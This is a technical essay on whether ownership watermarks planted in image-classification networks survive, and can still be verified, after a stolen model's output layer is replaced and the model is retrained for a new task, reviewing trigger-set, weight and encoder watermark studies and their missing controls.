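# Persistence of Ownership Watermarks When Stolen Models Are Transferred to New Tasks

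## What does a thief keep and discard when moving a stolen model to a new task?

An ownership watermark is a secret behaviour or pattern that a developer plants in a machine-learning model to recognise a stolen copy later. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, applied to neural networks a technique that owners of images, audio and video already used to hide identifying signals in their files. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training a model costs far more than copying one. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ArmSSL*, mention an image model from Meta that learned from one billion pictures on 512 graphics processors, and put the cloud bill for training at that scale above 500,000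 dollars.

A thief may have no use for a stolen model's original task, but can adapt the model to a new one, as engineers routinely do. This adaptation, called transfer, matters for watermarks because it usually replaces the part of the model that produces the outputs many ownership tests check.

### The backbone and the head

A classifier receives an input x, such as a photograph, and chooses among a fixed set of classes, its label space. Its layers, the successive stages of the calculation, fall into two groups:

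classifier(x) = head(backbone(x))

The backbone turns the photograph into features, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. The head, often a single layer, turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes modern vision models this way and adds that the backbone usually holds most of the parameters and learned visual knowledge.

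In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 39,209 images to distinguish 43 types of German traffic sign. Six convolutional layers, which detect local patterns anywhere in the image, feed two dense layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. These layers produce 512 features, which a final dense layer converts into 43 scores. A thief who wanted to classify US signs, and had 3,987 training photographs of 17 types, would have to discard that final layer because each of its 512 × 43 = 22,016 connection weights ties one feature to one type of German sign. The thief would replace it with a new layer of 512 × 17 = 8,704 randomly set weights and train on the US photographs.

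The thief keeps the backbone because it was the reason for the theft. This thief has about a tenth as many photographs as the owner had. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker with as much data as the owner could more easily train a model from scratch.

Some layers of a backbone are more reusable than others. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet image dataset into random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, held them fixed, and trained the remaining layers on the other half's classes. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Copying more layers reduced accuracy, partly because the upper layers had specialised in the original classes and partly because neighbouring middle layers had adapted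 to each other in ways that retraining could not recover. In nearly all the measurements in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), however, transferability first rises and then falls with depth, because the first two layers transfer poorly. The paper also finds that low-level features may be of little use when the new images have different small-scale patterns. A thief whose new task uses sufficiently different images may therefore have to retrain the lowest layers too.

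### How much of the model to retrain

The method that requires the least computation is to freeze the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only the new head. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras programming library, uses this method to turn a general image model into one that separates cats from dogs. The frozen backbone has 20,861,480 parameters and the new head has 2,049, so training changes about one parameter in ten thousand. After two passes through 9,305 pictures, the new classifier classified 97% of the validation images correctly.

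A backbone is fully frozen only if its weights and the running averages in its batch-normalisation layers both stay fixed. Many image models contain these layers, which use running averages of the data passing through them to rescale features. The averages can drift during training even though the training algorithm never adjusts them directly, and this changes the features. Keras stops updating the averages when a programmer freezes such a layer, but unfreezing it later can restart the updates unless the programmer prevents it.

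The thief can instead retrain some or all of the copied layers along with the new one. Yosinski and colleagues give the usual rule, which is to freeze the copied layers when the new dataset is small and the layers have many parameters, because the network would otherwise overfit, and to update them when data are plentiful. But updating can improve accuracy even with fewer than 4,000 images. When Li and colleagues moved their watermarked model from German traffic signs to US ones, training only the new layer gave 75.7% accuracy. Training the last two layers gave 85.1%, all the dense layers 90.3%, and the whole network 93.4%. The test set held only 340 images, but the differences are large, so a thief who wants a good product is unlikely to train only the new layer.

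Updating a backbone changes its features more for some inputs than for others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove this for a simplified network whose output is vᵀBx, where the matrix B represents the backbone and the vector v the head. Each training step changes B by a sum of terms, one for every training example xᵢ, and each term is a multiple of v xᵢᵀ. If an input u is at right angles to all the training examples, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, so every term vanishes when applied to u, and the features Bu do not change however long the training lasts. This exact result does not extend to deep networks, but in the paper's experiments the features of inputs that resembled the new training data still changed more than those of inputs that did not.

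An owner's secret test images may look nothing like the thief's new photographs, in which case their features would change less during fine-tuning, though this is an extrapolation because Kumar and colleagues did not study watermarks. They also found that features change 10 to 100 times less when one trains the new head before unfreezing the backbone than when one trains everything at once from a random head. fchollet recommends the same order because a random head causes large updates to the backbone that destroy what it has learned. A thief who follows this practice is therefore likely to do less damage to a watermark hidden in the backbone.

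### New data or a new task

A model's weights change more the further the new data and task are from the old, and the longer the retraining lasts. *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution* (Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, 2022) uses "fine-tuning" only for further training on the same task and the same kind of data. In transductive transfer, the task stays the same but the data change, for example when the same 43 German traffic signs are photographed with a different camera. In inductive transfer, the task itself changes, for example from recognizing German signs to recognizing US ones.

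The type of transfer also matters for an ownership test because it affects what the model outputs. After transductive transfer, the thief can keep the old head, in which case the model still outputs one of the 43 German classes. Inductive transfer normally removes that head, and the new task may not call for a single label. Geng and colleagues consider thieves who turn a classifier into a detector, which draws boxes around objects, or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. These thieves sometimes add layers between the backbone and the new head.

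Papers use the term "fine-tuning" differently. Kumar and colleagues use it for any training that updates the whole network, whatever the task. A claim that a watermark survives fine-tuning therefore may not cover a thief who changes the classes.

### Three kinds of watermark

A trigger-set watermark is a secret set of inputs that the model has learned to answer in a chosen, otherwise unlikely way. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class, such as "automobile", and trained the model on them along with its ordinary data. A model not derived from the owner's weights should match these labels only by chance, or about once in 43 attempts if the task is to classify 43 traffic signs. The watermark is stored in the network's weights, including those of the head, but the owner can check for it using only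 the labels that the suspect model returns for the secret images.

A weight watermark is a string of bits encoded in a model's parameters. Uchida and colleagues adjust the weights of one layer during training so that applying a secret key to the finished weights yields the owner's string, which had 256 bits in most of their experiments. Applying the key to an unmarked model gets about half the bits wrong, as guessing would. Uchida and colleagues chose to mark convolutional layers because people who adapt a model often discard its dense layers. The owner needs access to the suspect model's weights to apply the key, because the model's outputs don't reveal the string.

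An encoder is a backbone that its developer trains, often on unlabelled pictures, and distributes for others to build on. It has no head and therefore no classes, so its owner cannot plant a wrong label as a watermark and alters the features instead. Jiang and colleagues take pictures from one cluster in the encoder's feature space and train the encoder so that each picture and a copy bearing a secret pattern have features at right angles to each other. An unmarked encoder gives the two nearly the same features. If the thief sells access to the encoder itself, the owner compares the features of the two pictures. If the thief has put a classifier on top, the owner must look for a shift in its confidence when the pattern appears, often without knowing beforehand what the classifier is for.

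### What the owner can see

With black-box access, the owner can only send inputs to the suspect model and read its outputs, as any customer could. With white-box access, the owner can also read the weights and the values inside the network. *VertMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for language models in specialised fields, classes a method as white-box if its test needs the model's parameters or internal representations, and describes such methods as difficult to apply in practice. A thief who runs a paid service has little reason to hand over the weights, so white-box tests tend to assume there is a court or some other trusted examiner. The method of Li and colleagues, for example, includes a verification authority that can retrain the suspect model.

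A service that allows only black-box access may return the full list of features, a confidence for every class, or only the name of the winning class. When a thief rents out a stolen encoder, its features are the output, so any customer receives them. Once the thief adds a head to the encoder, those features become internal values, and the owner needs white-box access to see them.

### Whether the mark survives and whether anyone can check it

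When the thief freezes the German backbone and trains only the new layer for US signs, nothing below the head changes, so the backbone computes exactly what it computed for the owner on any picture. A bit string in a convolutional layer is intact, and a trigger planted in the features still has its full effect on them. The abstract images of a trigger set still produce the features that the old head converted into their assigned German signs. No experiment is needed to establish this, because it follows from freezing the backbone.

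The owner still can't verify the watermark by sending queries. If an abstract trigger image is supposed to be classified as "priority road", the US classifier has no such class to return. Classes that both countries share, such as stop signs, don't reliably help, because the new output layer learned "stop" from US photographs and nothing in that training links the label to an abstract image. Adi and colleagues concede that with a different number of classes "our method will probably break", and propose that the owner save the original output layer and put it back for the test. If the backbone was frozen, this restores the owner's network exactly. However, the test is no longer black-box, because replacing the layer requires access to the model's internals.

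Replacing the head does not affect a weight watermark. Anyone with the key and the model file can still read the string, but an owner who can only query the model cannot, and could not before the theft either. An encoder watermark is harder to classify as kept or discarded. The trigger still alters the features as it did before, but the owner can observe this only through a head that someone else trained, and that head may give little weight to the altered features.

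Once training reaches the backbone, the trace itself may decay. Bits can flip, the features of the secret images can drift away from those the old head was trained on, and an encoder's response to its trigger can shrink. White-box access does not help if the trace is gone. But updating a backbone does not necessarily erase what it learned. Yosinski and colleagues found that networks that began with copied layers and then trained in full for 450,000 steps on new classes were still 1.6% more accurate on average than networks trained on those classes alone. This gain does not identify an owner, but it shows that some effect of the first training remained. Li and colleagues could recover their own watermark from the US classifiers even when no layer was frozen.

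Whether the watermark survives is therefore a separate question from whether the owner can verify it, and a failed query test settles neither. A US classifier that returns none of the expected trigger labels may have lost the watermark, may still carry it intact beneath a new 17-class output layer, or may not derive from the owner's model at all. Comparing its weights with the original's would show which layers the thief had retrained, but the owner would need access to the suspect model's weights.

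## Does a trigger set still work after the output layer is replaced?

Adi and colleagues plant their 100 abstract trigger images by mixing them into ordinary training. They train one model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and add two trigger images to every batch of 100 photographs. One pass through the 50,000 training photographs takes 500 batches, so each trigger image appears about ten times per pass, while each photograph appears once. Over the whole of training, each trigger image appears about 600 times. The trained model gives all 100 images their planted labels, and its accuracy on ordinary test photographs is 93.8%, about the same as an unmarked model's 93.4%.

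An owner can also add the trigger set after a model has finished training, but the watermark is then more fragile. Adi and colleagues gave such a model a random new output layer and retrained the whole network on its original task, classifying images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Its trigger accuracy, the share of trigger images that receive their planted labels, fell sharply. It fell less in models that had learned the trigger images from the start, and the transfer experiments used only those models.

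A trigger set can still work after the output layer is replaced. Adi and colleagues also froze the backbone, randomised the output layer and trained only that layer on the original classes. Models watermarked from the start of training had roughly the same trigger accuracy as after gentler retraining, although the new layer was not trained on any trigger images. The layer learned "automobile" from photographs of cars, so it can give that label to an abstract picture only if the backbone gives the picture features similar to a car's. The test fails if the new task lacks the classes assigned to the trigger images, because the model can no longer return them.

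### Putting the original head back

Adi and colleagues propose putting the saved output layer back on the suspect model. To do this, someone must either load the model's weights or pass the 100 images through its backbone and record the features, so that the owner can apply the saved layer to them separately. With ResNet-18, the 18-layer network in these experiments, the record would be 100 lists of 512 numbers. If the thief has inserted extra layers before the new output layer, the owner must also find where the saved one belongs.

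The owner must have saved the head before the dispute. A linear layer with 512 inputs can assign any labels to 100 images if their features are linearly independent, so an owner who could build the head afterwards would get a perfect score from an unrelated model's backbone. Even an honestly saved head was trained on the trigger images, so the natural control would be to attach it to an independent backbone of the same design. Adi and colleagues do not report this control. Their baselines come from complete unmarked models that never went through a transfer.

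They tried three transfers, each time starting from a random new head and retraining every layer:

| Transfer | Accuracy on the new task | Trigger accuracy after transfer | Trigger accuracy of an unmarked model | Marked model's error on its original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 81.9% | 72% | 7% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% | 1% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 24% | 0% | 33.5% |

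In the ImageNet case, the planted label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 52 of the 100 images. All 100 images kept their planted labels after further training on ImageNet itself with the original output layer in place.

### Far above chance, and still a failed test

With K classes, an independent model matches each random label with probability p = 1/K, however similar the abstract images look to it. The probability of at least k matches in 100 is

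P = Σ C(100, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 100.

Chance would give about 10 matches with ten classes, 1 with a hundred, and 0.1 with a thousand. The probability of scoring this high by chance is below 10⁻⁴⁷ for 72 matches with ten classes, below 10⁻⁹⁵ for 62 with a hundred, and below 10⁻⁴⁸ for 24 with a thousand. The calculation assumes that the whole tested network is independent of the labels, which is not quite true once it includes the owner's head. But all three scores are so far above chance that coincidence is not a serious explanation for any of them.

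Random labels tend to make a trigger set less durable. When Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models carrying 200 trigger images, in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, images sharing a single label in most cases kept a higher trigger accuracy than images with various labels. However, a single label makes an unmarked model more likely to match the trigger set by accident, since a network that represents the images similarly may give them all the same answer. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a set of unrelated images that shared one label, and an unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 18.6% of them.

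All three transferred models fail Adi and colleagues' formal test, which accepts an ownership claim only if the model misclassifies at most a share ε of the trigger images. The same ε is the largest error rate the model may have on ordinary inputs, so the smallest value each marked model satisfies is its original test error (last column of the table). Those values allow the three models 6, 26 and 33 errors on the trigger images, but after transfer they made 28, 38 and 76. The ImageNet model would fail even with just under 50 errors allowed, the most that the security proof permits by requiring ε to be below 0.5, and Adi and colleagues expect ε to be much smaller than that. Their working rule for claiming a retrained model also requires it to stay accurate on the original test set, but a thief with a different task has no need to preserve that accuracy.

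The strict limit exists to stop impostors. Someone who never marked the model could submit ordinary photographs with deliberately wrong labels, such as pictures of one dog breed labelled as a similar breed. The proof assumes that whenever the model misclassifies one of these photographs, it chooses the impostor's label. The impostor would then match about 6, 26 or 33 labels in 100, depending on the model. Scores of 72 and 62 are well above those figures, but 24 is below the 33 an impostor might reach on ImageNet. Retraining probably also makes the restored network worse at its original task, which would help the impostor further.

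An owner with 24 matches has strong evidence of copying if a judge knows that the labels were random and that the owner committed to them beforehand. But a general rule awarding ownership to anyone with 24 matches would be unsafe.

### How far the features can drift

The reason a trigger image can keep its label through retraining is easiest to see with a linear head. Let φ be the image's features before transfer, and let wᵧ and bᵧ be the head's weights and bias for the planted label y. The planted label leads a rival class c by

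g(c) = (wᵧ − w_c)·φ + bᵧ − b_c.

Transfer changes the features to φ + δ. The saved head has not changed, so the lead becomes

g(c) + (wᵧ − w_c)·δ.

The image keeps its planted label exactly when this stays positive for every rival c. The second term can't be lower than −‖wᵧ − w_c‖ ‖δ‖, so the label is certain to survive if

‖δ‖ < the smallest value of g(c) / ‖wᵧ − w_c‖ over all rivals c.

The right-hand side is the image's margin, the distance from its features to the nearest boundary with another class. If the lead over the nearest rival class is 6 and the two weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, the margin is 3. A drift of length 2 then can't change the answer, and a drift of length 5 changes it only if it carries the features across a boundary, which for the nearest one means moving more than 3 towards it. In a space of 512 dimensions, a drift of length 5 in a random direction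 typically moves the features only about 5/√512 ≈ 0.2 towards any given boundary. But training rearranges the features to separate the new classes rather than moving them at random, and it may blur distinctions that mattered only for the old classes.

With a frozen backbone, the drift δ is zero, so restoring the original head recovers every trigger label. Once the backbone is also trained, trigger accuracy is the share of trigger images that have not crossed a decision boundary. Each image has 999 rival classes in a 1,000-class model, compared with nine in a ten-class model, which may be part of the reason the ImageNet watermark lost the most. Its planted label stayed in the top five for 52 images but ranked first for only 24. For the other 28, at most four rival classes had overtaken it, which is consistent with this explanation. Adi and colleagues did not measure margins or drift, so their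 results don't confirm that this is what happened inside the networks.

Yang and colleagues describe margin-based watermarking, in which the owner tries to enlarge the margins by relabeling a few training photographs at random and training the network to keep them as far as possible from any boundary. In their comparison, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but left a CIFAR-100 model at 41.2%, against 51.6% for an unmarked one. Ngo and colleagues describe a certified watermark whose mathematical guarantee covers any change to the weights, rather than the features, up to a set size. A thief who trains for long enough can exceed that size. In their tests, trigger accuracy fell for the certified watermark and four others, even though the fine-tuning photographs came from the same ten CIFAR-10 classes.

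### STL-10 is a mild test

The 72% result comes from a transfer that changes the images but barely changes the task. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes (airplanes, birds, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks), and the tenth is frogs in CIFAR-10 and monkeys in STL-10. The network must still make nearly all the same distinctions after the transfer, so its features need not change much.

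The retraining was also short. It made 20 passes through STL-10's 5,000 labelled training images in batches of 100, for a total of 1,000 updates, compared with 30,000 when the model first learned CIFAR-10. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a hundredth of its original starting value. The watermark still lost 28 of its 100 labels.

The transfer from CIFAR-100 to STL-10 is a better test because the two datasets' classes do not correspond, but it was just as short. The transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 is the most demanding of the three. It takes a model from 1,000 classes to ten and produces a classifier that someone might want to use. It also left the fewest labels in place.

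All three transfers were harsher than necessary because the whole network was retrained from a random head. Kumar and colleagues found that features change far less if the new head is trained first. Adi and colleagues did not try this. If a thief did, more trigger images might stay on the correct side of their decision boundaries.

### Triggers made from ordinary photographs

Abstract trigger images have little in common with the photographs a model normally handles, so retraining may discard whatever the network uses to recognise them. Several later schemes build trigger images from the training photographs themselves. These images are meant to make the network use the same features for the watermark as for its ordinary work, so that a thief could not remove the watermark without damaging the classifier. This is a good defence against a thief who wants the original classifier, but it is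 less clear that it works against one who wants a different classifier and doesn't mind damaging the old one.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, combine two photographs from different classes and assign the result to a third class. In the visible version, the two photographs occupy opposite corners of a larger picture whose other corners are white. In the less conspicuous version, each pixel is a weighted average of the corresponding pixels in the two photographs. They also disable a random selection of weights at each training step so that the watermark does not depend on just a few of them.

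They transferred marked models from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, from CIFAR-10 to the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After up to 200 passes through the new data, trigger accuracy was above 70% in every case. On the transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the visible version scored 82.2% and the averaged version 86.7%, while Adi and colleagues' scheme scored 41%, far below the 72% it had kept after transfer to STL-10. That drop could be due to the new classes, which were less similar to CIFAR-10's, or to the much longer training.

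The watermark survived transfer better than the coupling idea alone would predict. In the transfers to MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the original photographs dropped by more than 30%, yet most trigger images kept their labels.

However, Wen and colleagues kept the number of classes the same throughout. For the transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, for example, they picked ten of the hundred classes at random. The output layer therefore never had to change size, and they do not state which output layer they used for verification. Their accuracy figures on the original photographs make sense only if the outputs still stood for the original classes. They may have put the saved output layer back, or kept the old one and changed it so little in training that it still worked. The learning rates, between 0.0001 and 0.00001, make the second possibility plausible. In either case, the result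 does not show that an owner could verify the watermark under their threat model, where the owner sees only the answers from the thief's service, and those would be the names of the new classes.

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different kind of theft, in which the thief trains a new network on the stolen model's outputs. The method pastes part of an automobile photograph onto an airplane photograph and trains the model to classify the result as a bird. The paper also reports one ordinary transfer, from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, in which accuracy on the new task settled at 77.5% and the model still classified 67.5% of the trigger images as birds.

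The 67.5% is more than twice the 30% threshold that Lv and colleagues set for declaring a model stolen. They chose the threshold by testing 200 clean models and 200 marked ones, but they do not mention any that had been transferred to a new task. They also do not state whether the old output head or a new one gave the 67.5%. STL-10 includes airplanes, cars and birds, so an entirely new head could return the planted label as easily as the old one. The experiment shows that the association survived retraining on similar photographs, but not what would happen if the new task had no birds.

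### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not filled this gap. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that data from another domain would require new final layers, but limit their study to similar data so that they can evaluate the watermark across the whole network. They mainly investigate whether further training can restore lost labels.

Yang and colleagues made each trigger image from four shrunken training photographs, each from a different class, and labeled it with the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability. They retrained marked models for 100 passes through the data and treated any trigger accuracy above 20% as proof of theft. In a transfer from Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) to MNIST (digits), trigger accuracy ranged from 79.8% to 86.8%, depending on how much of the network they retrained and whether they began with a random output layer. It averaged 92.4%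 in transfers from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 and 74.5% from CIFAR-100 to a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Digit and clothing labels do not overlap, so this transfer does change the label space, although the number of classes again stays the same in every pair. The scores are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not state which head produced them. When they trained only the last layer on digits, trigger accuracy fell from 100% to about 86%. If they had restored the saved head to the frozen backbone, accuracy should have returned to 100%, unless something like the running averages in batch-normalisation layers had drifted. If they used the new head, it could only predict digits, and any match between the position of the predicted digit and that of the planted label would have been accidental. The CIFAR-10 result raises the same question, because its planted label was "frog", the one CIFAR-10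 class that STL-10 lacks.

The models also performed poorly on their new tasks. Their accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes averaged 8.7%, which is too low to be of use to a thief. A watermark that survives in such a model may not survive the training needed to make the model useful. Adi and colleagues' 2018 ImageNet experiment is still the more realistic guide, because its model reached 90.5% accuracy on the new task. Accuracy on the triggers in that experiment was 24%.

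Another kind of test looks for a difference in how similar the model's outputs are, so the thief's model does not have to return a planted label. The test can use either the full confidences or only the top predicted classes. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reports results for encoders trained on marked CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned on unmarked images from STL-10 or ImageNette. ImageNette has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but they include churches, chain saws and golf balls. Two of the four watermarking methods held up well and one did poorly. With the fourth, the difference was often much smaller or negative when the test used only the top predicted classes.

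A new output layer can still show traces of an old watermark even if it has no class for that watermark, although the owner may need to see the model's confidence scores to detect them. Jiang and colleagues put their watermark directly in an encoder's features. They could still verify ownership after fully retraining the models on new tasks for 30 to 100 epochs, until the models stopped improving.

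## Can retraining a suspect model bring a buried watermark back?

Adi and colleagues proposed testing a transferred model by attaching a saved copy of the owner's output layer. Li and colleagues instead replace the thief's output layer with a new one for the old classes, train the model briefly on the owner's ordinary photographs, and then look for the watermark. None of these photographs contains the trigger, so the training should not teach the watermark to a model that never had it. If that assumption holds, a positive result reflects something already in the network.

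### The null and true embeddings

The watermark is a small square of pixels, 6 by 6 in the traffic-sign model, whose input images measure 48 by 48. Pixel values in these images normally lie between 0 and 1. The owner's pattern p sets each pixel in the square to either 2,000 or −2,000, and the inverse pattern inv(p) swaps the two values. From the start of training, the model learns to meet two conditions for every photograph x whose correct class is y:

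null embedding: model(x with p) = y

true embedding: model(x with inv(p)) = y_W

The null embedding makes the model ignore an obvious disturbance. The true embedding, a more familiar kind of trigger, forces every image into one chosen class, y_W. To verify the watermark, an examiner applies both patterns to a set of test photographs. The null score is the share the model still classifies correctly, and the true score is the share it assigns to y_W. Both must exceed 80%, which Li and colleagues set slightly below the scores of marked models on validation images. They found that the null embedding alone gave some false positives, possibly because some regions of an image have little effect on a model's output.

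The null embedding is meant to stop a thief from adding a second watermark and claiming the model. When Li and colleagues added a second watermark to models marked with Adi and colleagues' abstract images, the thief's trigger set reached at least 93% accuracy and ordinary accuracy barely changed. The same attack on a traffic-sign model with a null embedding cut its ordinary accuracy from 96.1% to 11.2%. The owner cannot choose the pattern freely, because a digital signature over the owner's name and a timestamp determines the pixels, their position and the class y_W.

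### From German signs to US signs and back

Before any transfer, the marked German models had an average null score of 95.9% and a true score of 100%. Li and colleagues then trained these models, along with unmarked German models, for 200 passes on the US photographs at the four depths described earlier. At every depth, the US classifiers derived from marked and unmarked models differed in accuracy by at most four percentage points, so the watermark did little to reduce the model's usefulness for the new task.

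If y_W is a German sign that the US classifier lacks, the true embedding has no label to produce. The recovery then goes as follows:

1. The verification authority compares the suspect model's weights with the owner's to find out which layers the thief retrained.
2. It replaces the 17-class output layer with a randomly initialised layer for the 43 German classes.
3. It trains the same layers that the thief trained, for three passes through the owner's clean German photographs.
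4. It applies p and inv(p) to test photographs and computes the two scores.

| Layers retrained, in the transfer and again in the recovery | Accuracy on German signs after recovery | Null score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer only | 95.8% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Last two layers | 96.0% | 95.7% | 100% |
| All dense layers | 95.8% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Whole network | 95.8% | 92.9% | 100% |

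Every figure is an average over five models and is well above the threshold. The last row is the best test of persistence because it is the only one where the transfer changed the convolutional layers. It is also the only row where the null score is clearly lower than the accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 2.9 points, so retraining the whole network seems to have done some lasting damage.

That loss was tolerable for the traffic-sign model but might not be for others. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models began with a null score of only 84.1%, so losing three points would leave them at about 81%. Li and colleagues tested transfer and recovery only on traffic signs, where the old and new tasks are closely related.

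The recovery was short compared with the transfer. It used about 118,000 images, counting repeats, in three passes through the German photographs, while the transfer used about 797,000 in 200 passes through the much smaller US set. The original training took up to 120 passes through the German set.

### Why clean photographs can revive a trigger

When the thief has trained only the new layer, the true embedding can return, probably because the unchanged backbone gives trigger images features similar to those of ordinary photographs of the planted class. The same explanation probably applies to Adi and colleagues' models with a randomised output layer. The owner's training could produce this similarity because the old output layer had to recognise both kinds of image with a single set of weights for y_W. The null embedding returns for a related reason. If the backbone produces nearly the same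 features with and without p, any output layer that classifies the plain photograph correctly should also classify the altered one correctly. Li and colleagues did not compare the features directly, but their scores fit this account.

Research on attacks had already produced a similar effect. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) tied a hidden trigger to the features of a class that the released model did not contain. The trigger became active when someone else added that class using ordinary photographs, but its success rate fell to 0% once the new training changed layers earlier than the one the trigger was tied to.

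The return of Li and colleagues' watermark after full retraining therefore needs a further explanation. Their recovery procedure adds a class and also trains the whole network on its original task again. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) shows why this second step could matter. In its experiment, a German traffic-sign model slowly unlearned an ordinary trigger during fine-tuning on Belgian signs. That experiment measured how much of the trigger's effect remained after the transfer, while Li and colleagues measured how much of their watermark returned after further training on German signs.

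Ngo and colleagues explain the watermark's return by the shape of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The owner's training ends at a set of weights that works for both the ordinary images and the triggers. Fine-tuning moves the weights away, but perhaps not out of the surrounding basin, the region from which training on the ordinary images leads back to roughly the same weights. If the weights return, so does the watermark, even though the retraining used no trigger images.

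A simplified calculation shows when this can work. Let dᵢ be the distance that fine-tuning has moved the weights in direction i, and let hᵢ measure how steeply the loss on clean images rises in that direction. Near the original weights,

clean loss ≈ lowest loss + ½ Σ hᵢdᵢ²

A training step with learning rate η multiplies each displacement dᵢ by 1 − ηhᵢ. With η = 0.1, thirty steps shrink the displacement to 4% of its original size where hᵢ = 1, but only to 97% where hᵢ = 0.01. Clean data can therefore repair a trigger only if the trigger depends on weights that also matter for ordinary accuracy. The null embedding may help because it ties the watermark to the model's ordinary classifications. If fine-tuning has pushed the weights into another basin, this calculation no longer applies, and retraining may produce a model that classifies the photographs well but no longer responds to the trigger.

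### Restoration when the task stays the same

Ngo and colleagues tested whether retraining could restore watermarks from five trigger-set schemes, using a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained the marked models on 70% of their CIFAR-10 training images and set aside the rest for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model for 50 passes, then retrained it for 30 passes on its original images, without the triggers.

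The result depended heavily on the kind of trigger:

- Unrelated images, here photographs of house numbers, came back most clearly. In ResNet-18, their accuracy rose after fine-tuning at all three learning rates tried, although at the two higher rates it swung between low and high values.
- Images with added noise recovered up to 100% accuracy after fine-tuning at the lowest rate. At higher rates the trend was unclear, especially in the transformer.
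- Adversarial images, which carry small changes calculated to mislead a classifier, could recover after fine-tuning at the low or middle rate, but did not always do so.
- Photographs with text written across them recovered least, and retraining sometimes lowered their accuracy further.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that text-covered photographs share too many features with ordinary ones, so both fine-tuning and retraining disturb the model's response to them. House numbers have little in common with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so training on CIFAR-10 may leave the model's response to house numbers largely unchanged. The same may be true of Li and colleagues' trigger, because it uses pixel values of 2,000, which no photograph contains.

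These results fit the idea that restoration works if the weights have not moved far, but Ngo and colleagues used the fine-tuning learning rate as a stand-in for distance. A higher rate usually moves the weights further, though the distance also depends on the data, the optimiser and the length of training. They also plotted the path of the ResNet-18 weights after fine-tuning at the lowest rate. In most cases, the path turned sharply towards weights with a lower loss on the trigger images when retraining began. The plots compress millions of dimensions into two, and Ngo and colleagues warn that the earlier points are less accurate.

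The experiment does not test transfer to a new task, because it used the same dataset and the same ten classes throughout. The planted labels were always available, and the retraining did not have to undo a change of task. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a thief changes the classes, even though it covers only one pair of datasets.

### Neither paper ran the essential control

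The recovery procedure changes the suspect model before testing it, so the natural control is an unmarked model that goes through the same transfer and recovery. If the unmarked model also passed, passing the test would not show that a suspect model had ever carried the watermark. Neither paper reports this control.

Li and colleagues could have run the control on the US classifiers they had already trained from unmarked German models to compare accuracy. Each classifier would have needed only three more passes through the German photographs. They did report a false-positive rate of 0% after testing 1,000 random watermarks on each of ten unmarked German models, but those models had not been through a transfer or a recovery.

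Ngo and colleagues also trained unmarked models, again to compare accuracy, and did not fine-tune and retrain them. They still argue that only a previously marked model can reach high trigger accuracy when retrained. Their tests of copied models partly support this. They trained the copies from scratch on the marked models' answers, so the copies shared no weights with the originals. With noisy trigger images, the ResNet-18 copies scored 0% for four of the five schemes, and 30 passes of retraining on clean images did not improve the watermark. Clean data evidently did not create the trigger response by itself. However, these copies had learned from a marked model's answers and had always had the same ten classes, so they are no substitute for fine-tuning and retraining an unmarked model.

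There is also a reason to be careful with Li and colleagues' true scores of 100%. They tried random patterns on marked German models that carried other patterns, and the true score averaged 3.1%, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points. (The appendix appears to swap the labels of the true and null scores, and the figures here follow the main text.) If 3.1% of the patterns had scored 100% and all the others zero, the standard deviation would have been

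√(0.031 × 0.969) ≈ 17.3%

The two figures are almost the same. The extreme pixels probably overwhelm the photograph in a network that has not learned to handle that pattern, so every image gets the same answer. If so, an unmarked model has about one chance in 43 of scoring 100%, however many photographs the examiner uses. The perfect scores in all five of Li and colleagues' models at every depth cannot be due to luck, but an owner in a dispute may have only one model and one pattern. Planting several patterns would help. Li and colleagues found this feasible and recommended it in case one leaked.

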